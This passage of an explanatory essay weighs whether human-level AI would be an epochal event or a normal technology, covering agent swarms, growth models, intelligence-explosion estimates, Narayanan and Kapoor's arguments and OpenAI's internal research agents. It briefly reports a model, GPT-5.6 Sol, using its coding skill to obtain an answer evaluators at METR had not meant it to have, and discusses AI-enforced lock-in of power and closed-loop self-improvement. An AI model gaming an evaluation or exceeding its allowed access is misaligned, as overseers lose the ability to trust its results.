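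The best reply to Naam is that the experiments tested agents with little training in working together. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicted that developers would replace elaborate prompts with such training. The management researcher Ethan Mollick had expected people to spend a long time designing organisations of agents. By October 2026, in *The Dot and the Swarm*, he had decided this was a mistake and that organising work is "just one more thing AI can learn to do". Doubleword's *The swarm that designs itself* describes an early example of training agents to work together, the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. Its developer, Moonshot, used reinforcement learning to train the orchestrator, left the sub-agents unchanged, and reported that waiting time fell by a factor of 4.5.

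That is a gain in speed, which Naam accepts. OpenAI's proof about the equations of fluid flow is a stronger case. The economics writer Noah Smith, introducing Naam's essay, notes that many people attribute the proof to a large swarm of agents. But a single agent with the same budget might also have found it, though much later. Smith also doubts that the argument matters much while the underlying models keep improving steadily.

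Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* suggests a way to reconcile the two positions. Research can use only as much effort as people or software can divide, coordinate and recombine. If a laboratory has a million agents but can coordinate only a thousand, the rest add nothing. Coordination methods have mostly kept up with the supply of researchers, but they may not if AI makes that supply grow extremely fast. Naam's objection could therefore become more important as agents get cheaper.

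### Which tasks gain from more agents

A heat pump manufacturer studying twenty national markets could give each agent one country and have a checker compare the figures with their sources. A single five-year forecast for Poland would be harder to divide, because sales, prices and subsidies affect one another and the agents would have to keep agreeing on their assumptions. Proof search suits a swarm because a program can pick out the one attempt in thousands that works. One agent is usually better for a job it already does reliably, or for a decision where all the evidence fits into its context.

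Using a swarm of agents can be worthwhile for speed alone, such as when a security flaw must be fixed within hours. To test whether a team can also do things its members cannot, researchers could keep the model and the total number of tokens fixed, change one thing at a time, and grade the results on tests the agents had not seen.

| Comparison | What it would isolate |
|---|---|
| Ten separate copies, with a checker to pick the best answer, against one agent that works for longer | The effect of making several attempts |
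| Ten copies that communicate, against ten that do not | The effect of communication |
| Ten agents with different tools and information, against one agent with all of them | The effect of dividing up knowledge |

The researchers would then repeat each comparison with token budgets of, say, 10 million, 100 million and a billion. If the single agent caught up when it had ten times as many tokens, the team of agents would only have saved time. If the single agent's score levelled off below the team's however many tokens it used, integration would have added an ability. ARC Prize's figures already come close to showing that integrating memory adds an ability. No setting on the standard harness scored above 62.7 per cent, even at a cost of almost $50,000, while every setting on the adapter scored at least 96.7 per cent for less than half as much.

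## The case that human-level AI would be an epochal event

An epochal event is a change comparable in scale and permanence to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Farming raised the world's population from a few million to several hundred million, and people could not return to hunting and gathering because it would not have fed that many. Industry raised output per person many times over. The internet changed how people work, shop and meet, but economies kept growing at about their old rate.

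Some researchers expect AGI to be as significant as the agricultural and industrial revolutions, for several independent reasons. Cheap copies of a capable worker could transform employment even if AI never improved itself, and a dictator could use AI to hold power for centuries even in a stagnant economy. These outcomes also require different levels of ability. A system as capable as the median person could do a great deal of office work, but an intelligence explosion requires AI that can replace expert AI researchers.

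### Workers that can be copied

A country that wants more engineers has to wait about 25 years for them to grow up and train. A company that wants more copies of an AI engineer needs only more computers. Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital minds over biological ones, all of which increase with compute:

1. They take in and produce information faster. Today's models can read several books in seconds.
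2. They can think faster, either by speeding up each step or by following many lines of reasoning at once.
3. They can have a far larger working memory, and can memorise much of the internet.
4. They are not tied to one body, and can move to a faster or more efficient computer.
5. Operators can copy them exactly, back them up, pause them and restart them.
6. They can share experience. One copy's records can train the others, and identical copies can even pool the changes that learning makes to their weights.

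People gain from faster computers too, but much less. Genewein and colleagues also mention disadvantages of digital minds. Brains may use energy more efficiently, for example, and computers have to convert signals to interact with the physical world.

Each copy needs computing power, so the size of the workforce depends on what that power costs. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware and algorithms could cut the compute cost of a fixed AI workload by three-quarters every year, even if spending on chips stopped growing. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion in compute today would cost about $244,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten. The price of reaching a given benchmark score has recently fallen even faster, by a factor of 5 to 13 a year, partly because suppliers compete.

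Suppose a company can afford to run ten AGI systems in the year they first appear. If the number it can run on the same budget quadruples every year, it could run about 41,000 six years later. If the company also raised its spending 2.5-fold a year, as the industry has done for the past decade, it could run ten million.

Genewein and colleagues call this spread of cheap machine thinking "Cognitive Industrialization", and argue that it could happen even if the best models stopped improving. That makes it the least speculative of the arguments, but the number of AI workers could still be much smaller. The most useful systems may need far more compute than today's, and developers may prefer to use their chips for research. In cyber-defence and other contests, cheaper AI would also lead both sides to use more of it.

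### Output that buys more workers

The economist Robin Hanson divides human history into growth modes, long periods in which the economy doubled at a fairly steady pace. By his rough figures, it doubled about every 250,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every 1,000 years among farmers and every 15 years in the industrial era. If AI began a new mode with a similar jump in speed, the world economy would double every three weeks to three months. But this projection rests on only two past jumps, and the prehistoric figures are reconstructions.

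The speed-ups may have happened because larger populations produce more ideas, and better ideas make it possible to feed more people. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) cites the economist Michael Kremer's finding that growth over the past million years was roughly proportional to population size. Such growth is hyperbolic, meaning that its rate rises as the quantity grows, and in theory the quantity reaches infinity on a definite date.

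Such curves have misled people before. According to *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024), a 1960 model predicted that the human population would become infinite by 2026. Population growth instead slowed because richer families had fewer children.

In a 2021 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson argued that AI could restore the old feedback loop, because a richer society can buy more AI workers even though it does not have more children. He defined explosive growth as more than 30 per cent a year, which would double the world economy in under three years.

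A standard formula for output shows why this matters:

Y = K^α × L^(1−α)

Y is output, K is capital, such as machines and buildings, L is labour, and α is a number between 0 and 1, here 0.4. If a country doubles its capital but keeps the same number of workers, output rises by only 32 per cent. If it can also buy AI workers and so double L, output doubles, and the country can invest the proceeds in doubling both again.

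The pace then depends on how much the machines produce. Suppose a country invests a quarter of its output and loses 5 per cent of its machines a year to wear. If each dollar's worth of machines produces 33 cents a year, which is close to the figure in rich countries today, the economy grows by about 3 per cent a year. To grow by 30 per cent, each dollar's worth would have to produce about $1.40. The requirement would be higher still for chips, because they lose their value much faster than buildings. Being able to buy workers removes a limit on growth, but growth becomes explosive only if those workers are cheap and productive.

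Trammell and Korinek reviewed the economic models and concluded that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth and reduce the share of income that goes to workers. Automating research would speed up these changes but might not cause them on its own. Wages could rise or fall, since workers would get a shrinking share of a fast-growing total.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) reach a stronger result in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* They model two feedback loops: discoveries in one field help research in others, and higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5 per cent of research elsewhere led to infinite growth within six years. No real economy can grow infinitely, so the result is best read as showing that, under their assumptions, the loops more than offset the growing difficulty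 of research.

### An intelligence explosion

In 1965 I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, published the classic argument for an intelligence explosion. He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that surpassed people in all such activities could design a better machine. That machine could design one better still, and "the intelligence of man would be left far behind".

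Good's argument leaves out the size of each improvement. If the first machine's successor were 10 per cent better, the next 5 per cent better, the next 2.5 per cent better and so on, the improvements would continue forever, but the total gain would never exceed about 21 per cent.

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) turn this into a question that data can help answer. They assume that AI does all AI research and that the supply of chips is fixed, so progress can come only from software, which includes algorithms, data and training methods.

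In their simplest example, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two researchers. Suppose each doubling needs three times as many papers as the one before. The second doubling then takes six papers and three months, the third takes 18 papers and four and a half months, and progress keeps slowing. But if each doubling needs only one and a half times as many papers, the second takes six weeks, and every later one takes three-quarters as long as the one before. In theory, efficiency becomes infinite after eight months.

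Eth and Davidson summarise this contest between a growing workforce and harder problems in one number, *r*. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. To double efficiency, cumulative research must therefore grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), and each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the last. The AI workforce has meanwhile doubled, which halves the time. Each doubling therefore takes

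2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. Progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. The table shows the effect when the first doubling takes a month.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 53 months |
| 1 | The same | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 6.3 months |
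| 3 | 37% shorter | 2.7 months |

Even a fizzle could be fast at first. With *r* at 0.7, software would still improve about thirtyfold in the first ten months.

The formula assumes that twice as many researchers do twice as much useful work. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, multiply the exponent by a number, *p*, to allow for duplicated effort and the limited use of extra thinking without extra experiments. If *p* were 0.5, progress would still speed up with an *r* of 1.2, but each doubling would be about 6 per cent shorter than the last instead of 11.

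#### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate *r* by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast human research effort has grown. Eth and Davidson cite central estimates of 1.4 for image recognition and 0.8 for computer chess, and their own best guess is between 1 and 4. Davidson and Houlden later used a median of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

The staff of leading AI companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year, while the efficiency of AI at fixed tasks has grown about 2.5-fold. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, divides the logarithm of the second figure by that of the first and gets 1.07, with a 95 per cent range from 0.45 to 2.52. Because that range extends well below and above the threshold of 1, the data cannot show which side of it the world is on.

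Tadepalli also argues that, in his model, an explosion requires AI to take over a growing share of research tasks as well as become more efficient at those it can already do. The usual models imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models, and Tadepalli finds this implausible. If AI only became more efficient, the tasks left to people would limit progress, while if it only learned new tasks, developers would have to spread the same chips over more and more work.

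He uses METR's time horizons to estimate how quickly AI is taking over tasks, and finds that the pace is probably more than fast enough. Efficiency is the more likely obstacle. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of his simulations, but he warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, because he chose the inputs to span the published evidence. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth. Better measurements of efficiency would therefore settle more of the dispute than any other data.

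#### Experiments and training time

Tadepalli's model leaves out the compute that researchers need for experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) finds that this need could determine whether an explosion happens. If more thinking can replace experiments, an explosion is possible. Otherwise, a fixed supply of chips limits progress no matter how many AI researchers there are, unless conditions are so favourable that a constant number of human researchers could have caused an explosion on their own.

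Eth and Davidson reply that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs, and that small experiments can predict the results of large ones. OpenAI forecast some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. But Eth and Davidson concede that if useful experiments must be nearly as large as the latest models, this reduction may disappear as the models grow.

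Ord points to another constraint, the *generation time*, which is how long it takes to get from one AI system to a better one. In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined AI systems doing research that would double the speed of computers, and so their own speed, in two years. The next doubling would take one year and the next six months, so an infinite number would fit into four years. Ord proves that a curve can reach infinity in a finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. If every new system takes at least a month to train, at most 12 generations fit into a year, and progress stays finite however large each improvement is.

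Ord therefore thinks an explosion might go through several phases. Growth would speed up while AI shortened the generation time, settle at a fast but steady rate once AI could shorten it no further, and then level off near some limit. Growth would not become infinite, but that gives little reassurance, because even if AI only ever made research ten times faster, each year would bring a decade of progress.

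Davidson and Houlden's forecast is also less extreme than the bare formula. They think an explosion would have about a 60 per cent chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into one, and a 20 per cent chance of compressing more than ten. Their estimates rely heavily on guesswork about how far software could improve, and they call the model a "back-of-the-envelope calculation".

### Thorstad's objections and the replies

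David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, rejects the *singularity hypothesis*, the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He disputes the growth that is supposed to follow once AI reaches roughly human intelligence, but not that AI might reach that level.

He says such a claim needs extraordinary evidence, because it requires growth to keep accelerating until machines are as far beyond people as people are beyond mice. In *Rebooting the singularity*, Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson reply that a weaker version of the hypothesis is nearly as worrying for safety and much easier to defend. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, the abstract of a philosophy talk, similarly calls the most extreme scenarios highly improbable but takes seriously the possibility that self-improvement could quickly bring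 dangerous changes. The weaker hypothesis claims much less than the original, since an AI that made three years of progress in one might be dangerous without leaving human intelligence far behind.

Thorstad next objects that good ideas get harder to find. In the United States, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. Research productivity in semiconductors fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, and only huge increases in labour and capital kept chips improving.

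However, *r* already takes this difficulty into account. In the same history of chips, Eth and Davidson cite an estimate that each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research has halved the cost of computing about seven times. This corresponds to an *r* of about 7, though they think this may be too high. Progress outpaced the difficulty even as ideas became much harder to find. Thorstad's evidence shows that research needs more and more effort, but not that a growing population of AI researchers would fail to supply it.

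His point about bottlenecks is harder to answer. As with teams of agents, the steps that nobody can speed up limit the speed of the whole. John Schulman similarly said in Patel's September 2026 debate that a model that writes far more code than a person does not make a researcher 100 times as productive. Tadepalli answers that the part AI cannot do also shrinks. If it fell from a tenth of the work to a hundredth, the maximum speed-up would rise from 10 times to 100 times. This answer holds only if every essential task can eventually be automated.

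Physical limits will stop any explosion eventually. Thorstad notes that the smallest transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom, and that new chip plants cost billions of dollars. A software explosion could avoid these limits for a while, so how far it could go would depend on how much software can still improve. Eth and Davidson estimate that a human brain performs around 10²⁴ operations while growing up, whereas the largest AI models of early 2025 used nearly 10²⁶ in training. If the brain estimate is right, AI could learn at least a hundred times more efficiently than it did then.

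Thorstad also argues that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear growth in intelligence. One of his examples is computer chess, where programs' Elo ratings have risen by similar amounts each year while the compute they used has multiplied. He adds that the best chips had 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, though few people would call computers 33 million times more intelligent.

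Ord replies that the answer depends on the scale. Elo is logarithmic, with every 400 points multiplying a player's odds against a fixed opponent by ten, so progress that is linear in Elo is exponential in odds. Neither scale is obviously the right measure of intelligence. To avoid this problem, Eth and Davidson measure software improvements by their effect on AI research, although they admit that this unit is hard to define before AI does all the research.

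Thorstad's final objection is to the philosopher David Chalmers's argument that small differences in ability can make large differences to what people design. Chalmers compared Turing, who helped to invent the computer, with an average person. Thorstad answers that one example from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, cannot show that progress will continue through many rounds of self-improvement.

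This objection also applies to newer evidence. The November 2026 survey *What Improves, Who Drives It* warns that even proven gains over a few generations of self-improving systems do not imply sustained acceleration. Ord agrees that nobody can confirm or rule out an explosion from measurements over a limited period unless they already know the shape of the whole curve. Thorstad's arguments are therefore strong reasons not to be confident that an explosion will happen, but they don't justify confidence that it won't.

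### Power and values that could last

An event can also be epochal because it is irreversible. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in 2022 that AGI would make it possible to fix a set of values or a form of government in place for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years, which they call *lock-in*.

Past rulers could not do this because they died, their successors wanted different things, soldiers sometimes refused orders, and later generations disagreed about what founding documents meant. A regime run by AGI could avoid each of these problems. It could store AI systems with a detailed understanding of its founders' wishes and consult them on new questions. It could also use backups to restore any official whose values had drifted, and employ police and soldiers that never grew old or changed sides.

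Digital storage makes preservation fairly easy. Suppose the regime keeps three copies of a record and regularly corrects any copy that disagrees with the other two. If each copy independently has a one-in-a-million chance of a particular error between checks, the chance that at least two have it is about three in a trillion. More copies, kept in different places, would reduce this further.

Besides accurate records, the regime would need AI systems that went on doing what it intended, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee that for a year, let alone a million. It would also need to be so dominant that no rival could overthrow it, or to belong to a coalition that never broke up. Finnveden and his colleagues show that lasting control may be technically possible, not that it is likely. But lock-in doesn't require fast economic growth or superintelligence. It could also preserve something good,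 such as a constitution that protects minorities, although even good rules could do harm if later generations could never correct them.

### Many upheavals at once

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, of the research group Forethought, argued in 2025 that AI could bring a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. They reasoned that the total research effort of AI systems is growing far faster than that of humans, so it could soon exceed human effort even without an extreme intelligence explosion.

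"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" asks readers to imagine the discoveries of the past hundred years happening in ten. The six and a half years between the discovery of nuclear fission and the first atomic test would shrink to about eight months, and the 13 days of the Cuban missile crisis to 31 hours. Courts, parliaments and peace talks would not speed up as much. Governments might have to deal with new weapons, AI-assisted coups, claims to resources in space and the moral status of digital minds at the same time.

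Progress would probably be much more uneven than this picture suggests. A thousand AI mathematicians could work through a backlog of conjectures in weeks, but a trial that measures whether patients survive for five years would still take five years. Even if only a few fields sped up, the strain on institutions could be severe, especially if those fields included weapons or surveillance.

Genewein and colleagues also suggest that, if AI progress keeps accelerating, it might be more accurate to imagine a series of transformations across science and technology than a single step when AGI arrives. This is plausible because AI's abilities are so uneven that the first system to match the median person on most tasks will already be far better than people at many of them. Mathematics has begun to change before AI can do most office jobs, and work that depends on experiments or physical skill may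 change much later.

A series of changes could still be epochal. The industrial revolution brought cotton mills, railways and electric power over more than a century, and the gaps between them gave people time to pass factory laws and build sewers. Whether AI would leave such gaps depends partly on *r*. If the first doubling of software efficiency took a month, a thousandfold improvement would take more than four years with *r* at 0.7, and about six months with *r* at 1.2. In the faster case, even a government that noticed each change promptly would have little time to respond before the next.

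## The case that AI is a normal technology

In April 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that compares AI with electricity and the internet. They expect AI's economic and social effects to take decades, giving governments far more time to respond than forecasts of an intelligence explosion suggest. They also think people can stay in control of AI without drastic new policies or technical breakthroughs.

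A normal technology can still have large effects. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) called AI "a transformative technology on the scale of the industrial revolution". A change of that size would be epochal, so Narayanan and Kapoor's disagreement with the epochal view is about how fast the change would come and whether AGI would set it off.

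### From invention to adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between *invention*, the development of new AI methods and abilities; *innovation*, the development of products that use them; and *adoption*, the decision to use those products. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they also distinguish the time individuals need to learn a tool from the longer time needed to change organisations and laws.

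For the heat pump manufacturer, a new language model is an invention, and software that uses it to write market reports is an innovation. Analysts might take months to learn when to trust the software's figures, and the company might take years to decide who is responsible for a wrong forecast and whether it still needs junior analysts. A better model would speed up the writing but might do little to speed up those decisions. Institutions can delay a technology for a long time. Air traffic control still relies on mid-20th-century equipment, although the drawbacks of not modernising are obvious.

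Narayanan and Kapoor also warn against confusing deployment with use. A company can offer a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but almost a year after OpenAI released its first "thinking" models in ChatGPT, fewer than 1 per cent of users chose them on any given day. In World Bank slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan reports that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

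These figures are from 2025 or earlier, and one of them also supports the other side. Use of thinking models rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. A badly designed menu, which OpenAI fixed with a single release, was partly responsible for what had seemed to be a slow change in human habits.

### Why AGI would not be a milestone

In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project had a clear goal, since a nuclear explosion would be unmistakable, and the bomb immediately affected the war and world politics. They expect AGI to have neither a clear point of success nor an immediate effect. No threshold of ability has special significance, so people could argue for years about whether AGI had been achieved, and achieving it would not by itself change what businesses or governments should do.

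Proponents of the view that AI is a normal technology imagine a much more competent version of OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model that could search the web and use tools. The imagined system would play superhuman chess by downloading a chess program. It might satisfy several definitions of AGI and still fail at many real jobs, partly because it could not learn from experience without retraining.

They see a different problem with OpenAI's definition, which is based on economically valuable work. Whether AI can replace a medical researcher depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on patients, which no laboratory test of the AI can settle. The definition describes the state of the world, so people could apply it only in retrospect. The dispute over GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 fits their expectation that people would disagree about whether AGI had arrived.

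But a change can be fast without having a clear starting date. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply, criticizes Narayanan and Kapoor for inferring too easily from AI's gradual effects that it is continuous with past technologies. Effects may be gradual only at first. Narayanan and Kapoor argue well against treating the word "AGI" as an alarm, but their argument gives little indication of how fast things will move afterwards.

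### Bottlenecks between complementary tasks

Their argument about speed depends more on economics. Suppose an analyst spends 40 hours on each market report, half of it finding figures, calculating and drafting, and the other half interviewing installers, agreeing assumptions with managers and answering the board's questions. If an AI did all of the first half instantly, each report would take 20 hours and the analyst could produce twice as many.

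A more powerful AI that did the same tasks would not increase the analyst's output any further, because the automated half of the work already takes no time. To produce ten times as many reports, the analyst would have to hand over work that fills 36 of the 40 hours. The company might gain less than the analyst does. If the board used to discuss two reports and now has time for only three, it will make only 50% more decisions, however many reports it receives.

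Economists describe the same problem for a whole economy with a formula like this:

Y = [½ × A^ρ + ½ × H^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is output, A is the amount of work that AI does, and H is the amount of work that only people can do. ρ sets how easily one kind of work can make up for a shortage of the other. Fourati averages AGI scores with the same kind of formula. If A and H both start at 1 and H stays at 1, output grows as follows.

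| How easily AI's work replaces people's | Output when A = 10 | Output when A = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Easily (ρ = 0.5) | 4.3 | 266 |
| Moderately (ρ close to 0) | 3.2 | 32 |
| With difficulty (ρ = −1) | 1.8 | 2.0 |

In the last row, no amount of AI can more than double output. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the weakest sector to limit long-run growth. Many forecasts of explosive growth use a standard formula of the moderate kind, so they partly leave out this bottleneck by assumption. In a talk described in *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026), the economist Tyler Cowen similarly expects human bottlenecks to limit the effect of AI, with annual growth rising from about 2 per cent to 2.5. After 30 years, the economy would be 2.1 times its present size instead of 1.8.

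Bottlenecks also protect jobs, because workers move to the remaining tasks, which become more valuable as the automated ones get cheaper. Prospect gives the example of the Mayo Clinic, which uses more than 250 AI models but employs more radiologists than before. People expected AI to take over reading scans, but radiologists also advise other doctors and carry out procedures.

The argument's weakness, however, is that the table keeps H fixed. More capable AI would take over some of the tasks in H, raising the limit each time.

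### Electricity and the productivity J-curve

Around 1900, steam engines supplied about 80 per cent of the power that drove machinery in American factories. According to Devine (1983), electric motors did not reach a similar share, 78 per cent, until 1929, 45 years after a factory first used one. Devine calls this transition perhaps the most rapid and complete of its kind.

Many factories that adopted electricity early replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to every machine. The larger gains came when factories gave each machine its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work rather than around the shafts, but this often required new buildings and retraining staff.

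Economists call the resulting pattern the *productivity J-curve*. If a company moves ten of its 100 employees from serving customers to redesigning its work around AI, it might serve 10 per cent fewer customers with the same staff. Its measured productivity would then fall by 10 per cent, although those ten people are creating something valuable. If the redesigned company later serves 30 per cent more customers than it did at first, its productivity will have dipped and then risen well above its starting point, roughly in the shape of a J.

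The J-curve makes early productivity statistics hard to interpret. Disappointing figures could mean that AI isn't very useful, or that companies are in the dip before a large gain. The J-curve explains why benefits might be late, but it cannot show how large they will be.

Electrification is also an imperfect comparison because AI needs no new wiring on the factory floor. Tomašev and colleagues think the speed of adoption depends on the cost of replacing human labor with agents. If common standards brought the cost of connecting agents close to zero, they would expect "hyper-adoption", with networks of agents growing too fast for safety measures to keep up. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that instant deployment has removed one barrier, but think this has made diffusion only slightly faster.

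Past technologies may be the wrong comparison for AI. *Big tech transitions are slow with implications for AI* points out that farming took thousands of years to spread and industry took centuries, and guesses that AI will take decades. A commenter replies that this holds only if AI is comparable to other new technologies. An AI that could learn a job the way a new employee does might be more like an extra worker, and companies absorb those in weeks. An AI might also help reorganise the company that buys it, whereas an electric motor could not redesign the factory floor. By late 2026 this was still mostly a future possibility, since Epoch AI's tests found no model that met its standard for an employee.

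### Intelligence and power

Narayanan and Kapoor think that many warnings about AGI confuse capability with power. Capability is how well a system can solve specified tasks. Power is the ability to change the environment, and it depends on the access people give a system. They find both capability and power in Dario Amodei's description of powerful AI. Proving unsolved theorems is a capability, but ordering materials and directing experiments also require accounts, equipment and permission. An AI that designs a dangerous chemical cannot make it unless someone gives the AI a laboratory or follows its instructions.

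They therefore reject the idea of a critical level of ability beyond which people must lose control. Businesses have good reasons not to deploy systems they cannot supervise, they argue, and regulation can strengthen those reasons. They apply a similar argument to countries. Knowledge of how to build models spreads quickly, so a lead of a few months in invention matters less than how well a country puts AI to use. (They leave military AI out of this argument.)

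The distinction is useful, but capability can be a means of getting power. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, used its coding skill to get an answer that METR had not meant it to have. People do decide how much power to give AI, as Narayanan and Kapoor say, but competition may lead companies to give it more access than they would like. If a rival's agents negotiate contracts in minutes, a company that insists on a week of human review may lose deals.

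### Whether AI could remove its own bottlenecks

Genewein and colleagues accept that many cognitive tasks may still need people and that these tasks would become economic bottlenecks, but they add that the bottlenecks would increase the pressure to automate them. For example, when analysts spend half their time drafting, interviews are only one part of the remaining work. Once AI does the drafting, interviews may be the largest part of the job, and an AI that could do them would be worth far more than before.

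In *AI is not a normal technology*, the pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026) argues that the whole dispute depends on whether AI can eventually do everything people can. Developers could pay people to record any kind of work and then train on the recordings, and theahura has heard no explanation of why this would fail for any task, including managing other AIs. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* adds that earlier machines left people able to move from muscle work to brain work, but it is less clear where they would go if AI does the brain work as well.

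Narayanan replied to this kind of argument in a 2026 note on Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI does. He expects AI to take over anything that people understand well enough to specify as a task. People would do the "interstitial" work between tasks, which is essential but hard to formalise, such as noticing that a project no longer serves its purpose. He predicts that even automating 100 per cent of the tasks in most cognitive jobs would not cause an abrupt change.

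That prediction is bold, but it depends on where a task ends. If an AI can also notice that the project has lost its purpose, Narayanan's human bottleneck disappears. Bottlenecks that come from rules and physical processes are firmer. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) gives the example of medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years. The three researchers do not treat such limits as permanent, and in November they announced an organisation to study how institutions could change them. Their programme therefore implies that the pace of change is partly a political choice.

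### Large effects inside a few laboratories

AI could also transform AI research long before it changes hospitals or law firms. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes a METR report on Anthropic, whose benchmark scores improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two. METR attributed 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI assistance, with substantial uncertainty, which would mean that progress without that help would have been about 1.2 times the old pace. Anthropic commissioned the report and redacted the most useful evidence, so outsiders can't properly check the estimate.

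In his note, Narayanan warns against treating automated tasks, faster progress and an intelligence explosion as the same thing. He cites software engineering as a precedent. Many companies now have AI write nearly all their code, but they still need engineers, and he sees only a moderate increase in how fast they release software. Research has another problem, which he calls the "production-progress paradox". Individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures, and AI could make this worse if everyone relies on similar models and ends up with similar ideas.

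Narayanan and Kapoor treat AI self-improvement as the most likely way for their view to fail. They would expect products and adoption to move at human speed even if AI methods improved without limit. That slower pace would protect the economy from sudden change more than it would protect people from a dangerous system inside one company. Narayanan accepts that a fully closed loop, in which AI develops its successors without people, could upset the balance that keeps humans in control.

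### Predictions that would separate the two views

Benchmark scores cannot settle this dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, so they say a breakthrough should not count as evidence against their view and a disappointing model should not count as evidence for it. The two views differ more on the following points.

| What to watch | If AI is a normal technology | If AGI brings rapid, epochal change |
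|---|---|---|
| Companies where AI does almost every specifiable task | They still need many people, and output rises moderately | A few people, or none, produce many times as much |
| Forecasting elections, or persuading people to act against their own interests | AI does not meaningfully outperform trained people | AI pulls well ahead |
| AI research without human direction | Experiments, data and judgement keep limiting progress | Each generation of AI arrives sooner than the last |
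| Economic growth once AI can do most cognitive work | Any rise takes decades | Growth reaches tens of per cent a year within a few years |

Growth is the most important of these but also the slowest to show, and a J-curve could hide the start of a boom. The forecasting test would produce a result sooner. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that trained teams with simple tools already come close to the best forecasts the available information allows, so extra intelligence can add little. Scott Alexander, a writer who co-wrote the fast-takeoff scenario *AI 2027*, sees no reason why evolution should have brought people so near the limit. Judges would have to fix in advance which tools the human teams could use, because a team that relied on the latest AI would no longer be independent of the AI it was competing against.

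Two earlier predictions will also soon be tested. Narayanan and Kapoor told the *AI 2027* team that the world in 2027 would look much as it did in 2025. According to *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan also said he would revise his view if a general assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. Agents can now fill in forms and operate ordinary software, so he is closer to having to revise his view than he was in 2025, though much depends on how reliably an assistant has to work before it counts.

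On self-improvement, Kapoor and colleagues plan to keep testing whether agents can carry out open-ended AI research. In their first tests, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that frontier agents wrote. If later reviewers accepted such papers, and laboratories that relied on the agents began to advance faster than those that did not, one of the main bottlenecks in the normal-technology argument would be weakening. Narayanan and Kapoor say that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong.

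## Is AI already speeding up research and the economy?

By late 2026 AI had clearly sped up work inside the companies that build it, but there was little sign of higher productivity elsewhere. Both views allow for AI research to change first, so this pattern does not favour either. They differ on whether faster work on AI leads to ever faster progress, and on how soon the effects would reach the rest of the economy.

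### Agents at work inside OpenAI

In September OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research staff were getting 3.1 workdays of effort from agents for every workday of their own. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at public prices. Daily use had reached $2,400 by October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), although some of the rise came from switching to more expensive models.

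OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published in November 2026, estimates how often the agents succeed, which heavy use alone does not prove. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents finished 46 per cent without human help in October, up from 23 per cent in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Success also varied with the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at 79 per cent of jobs that involved watching a training run for problems, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

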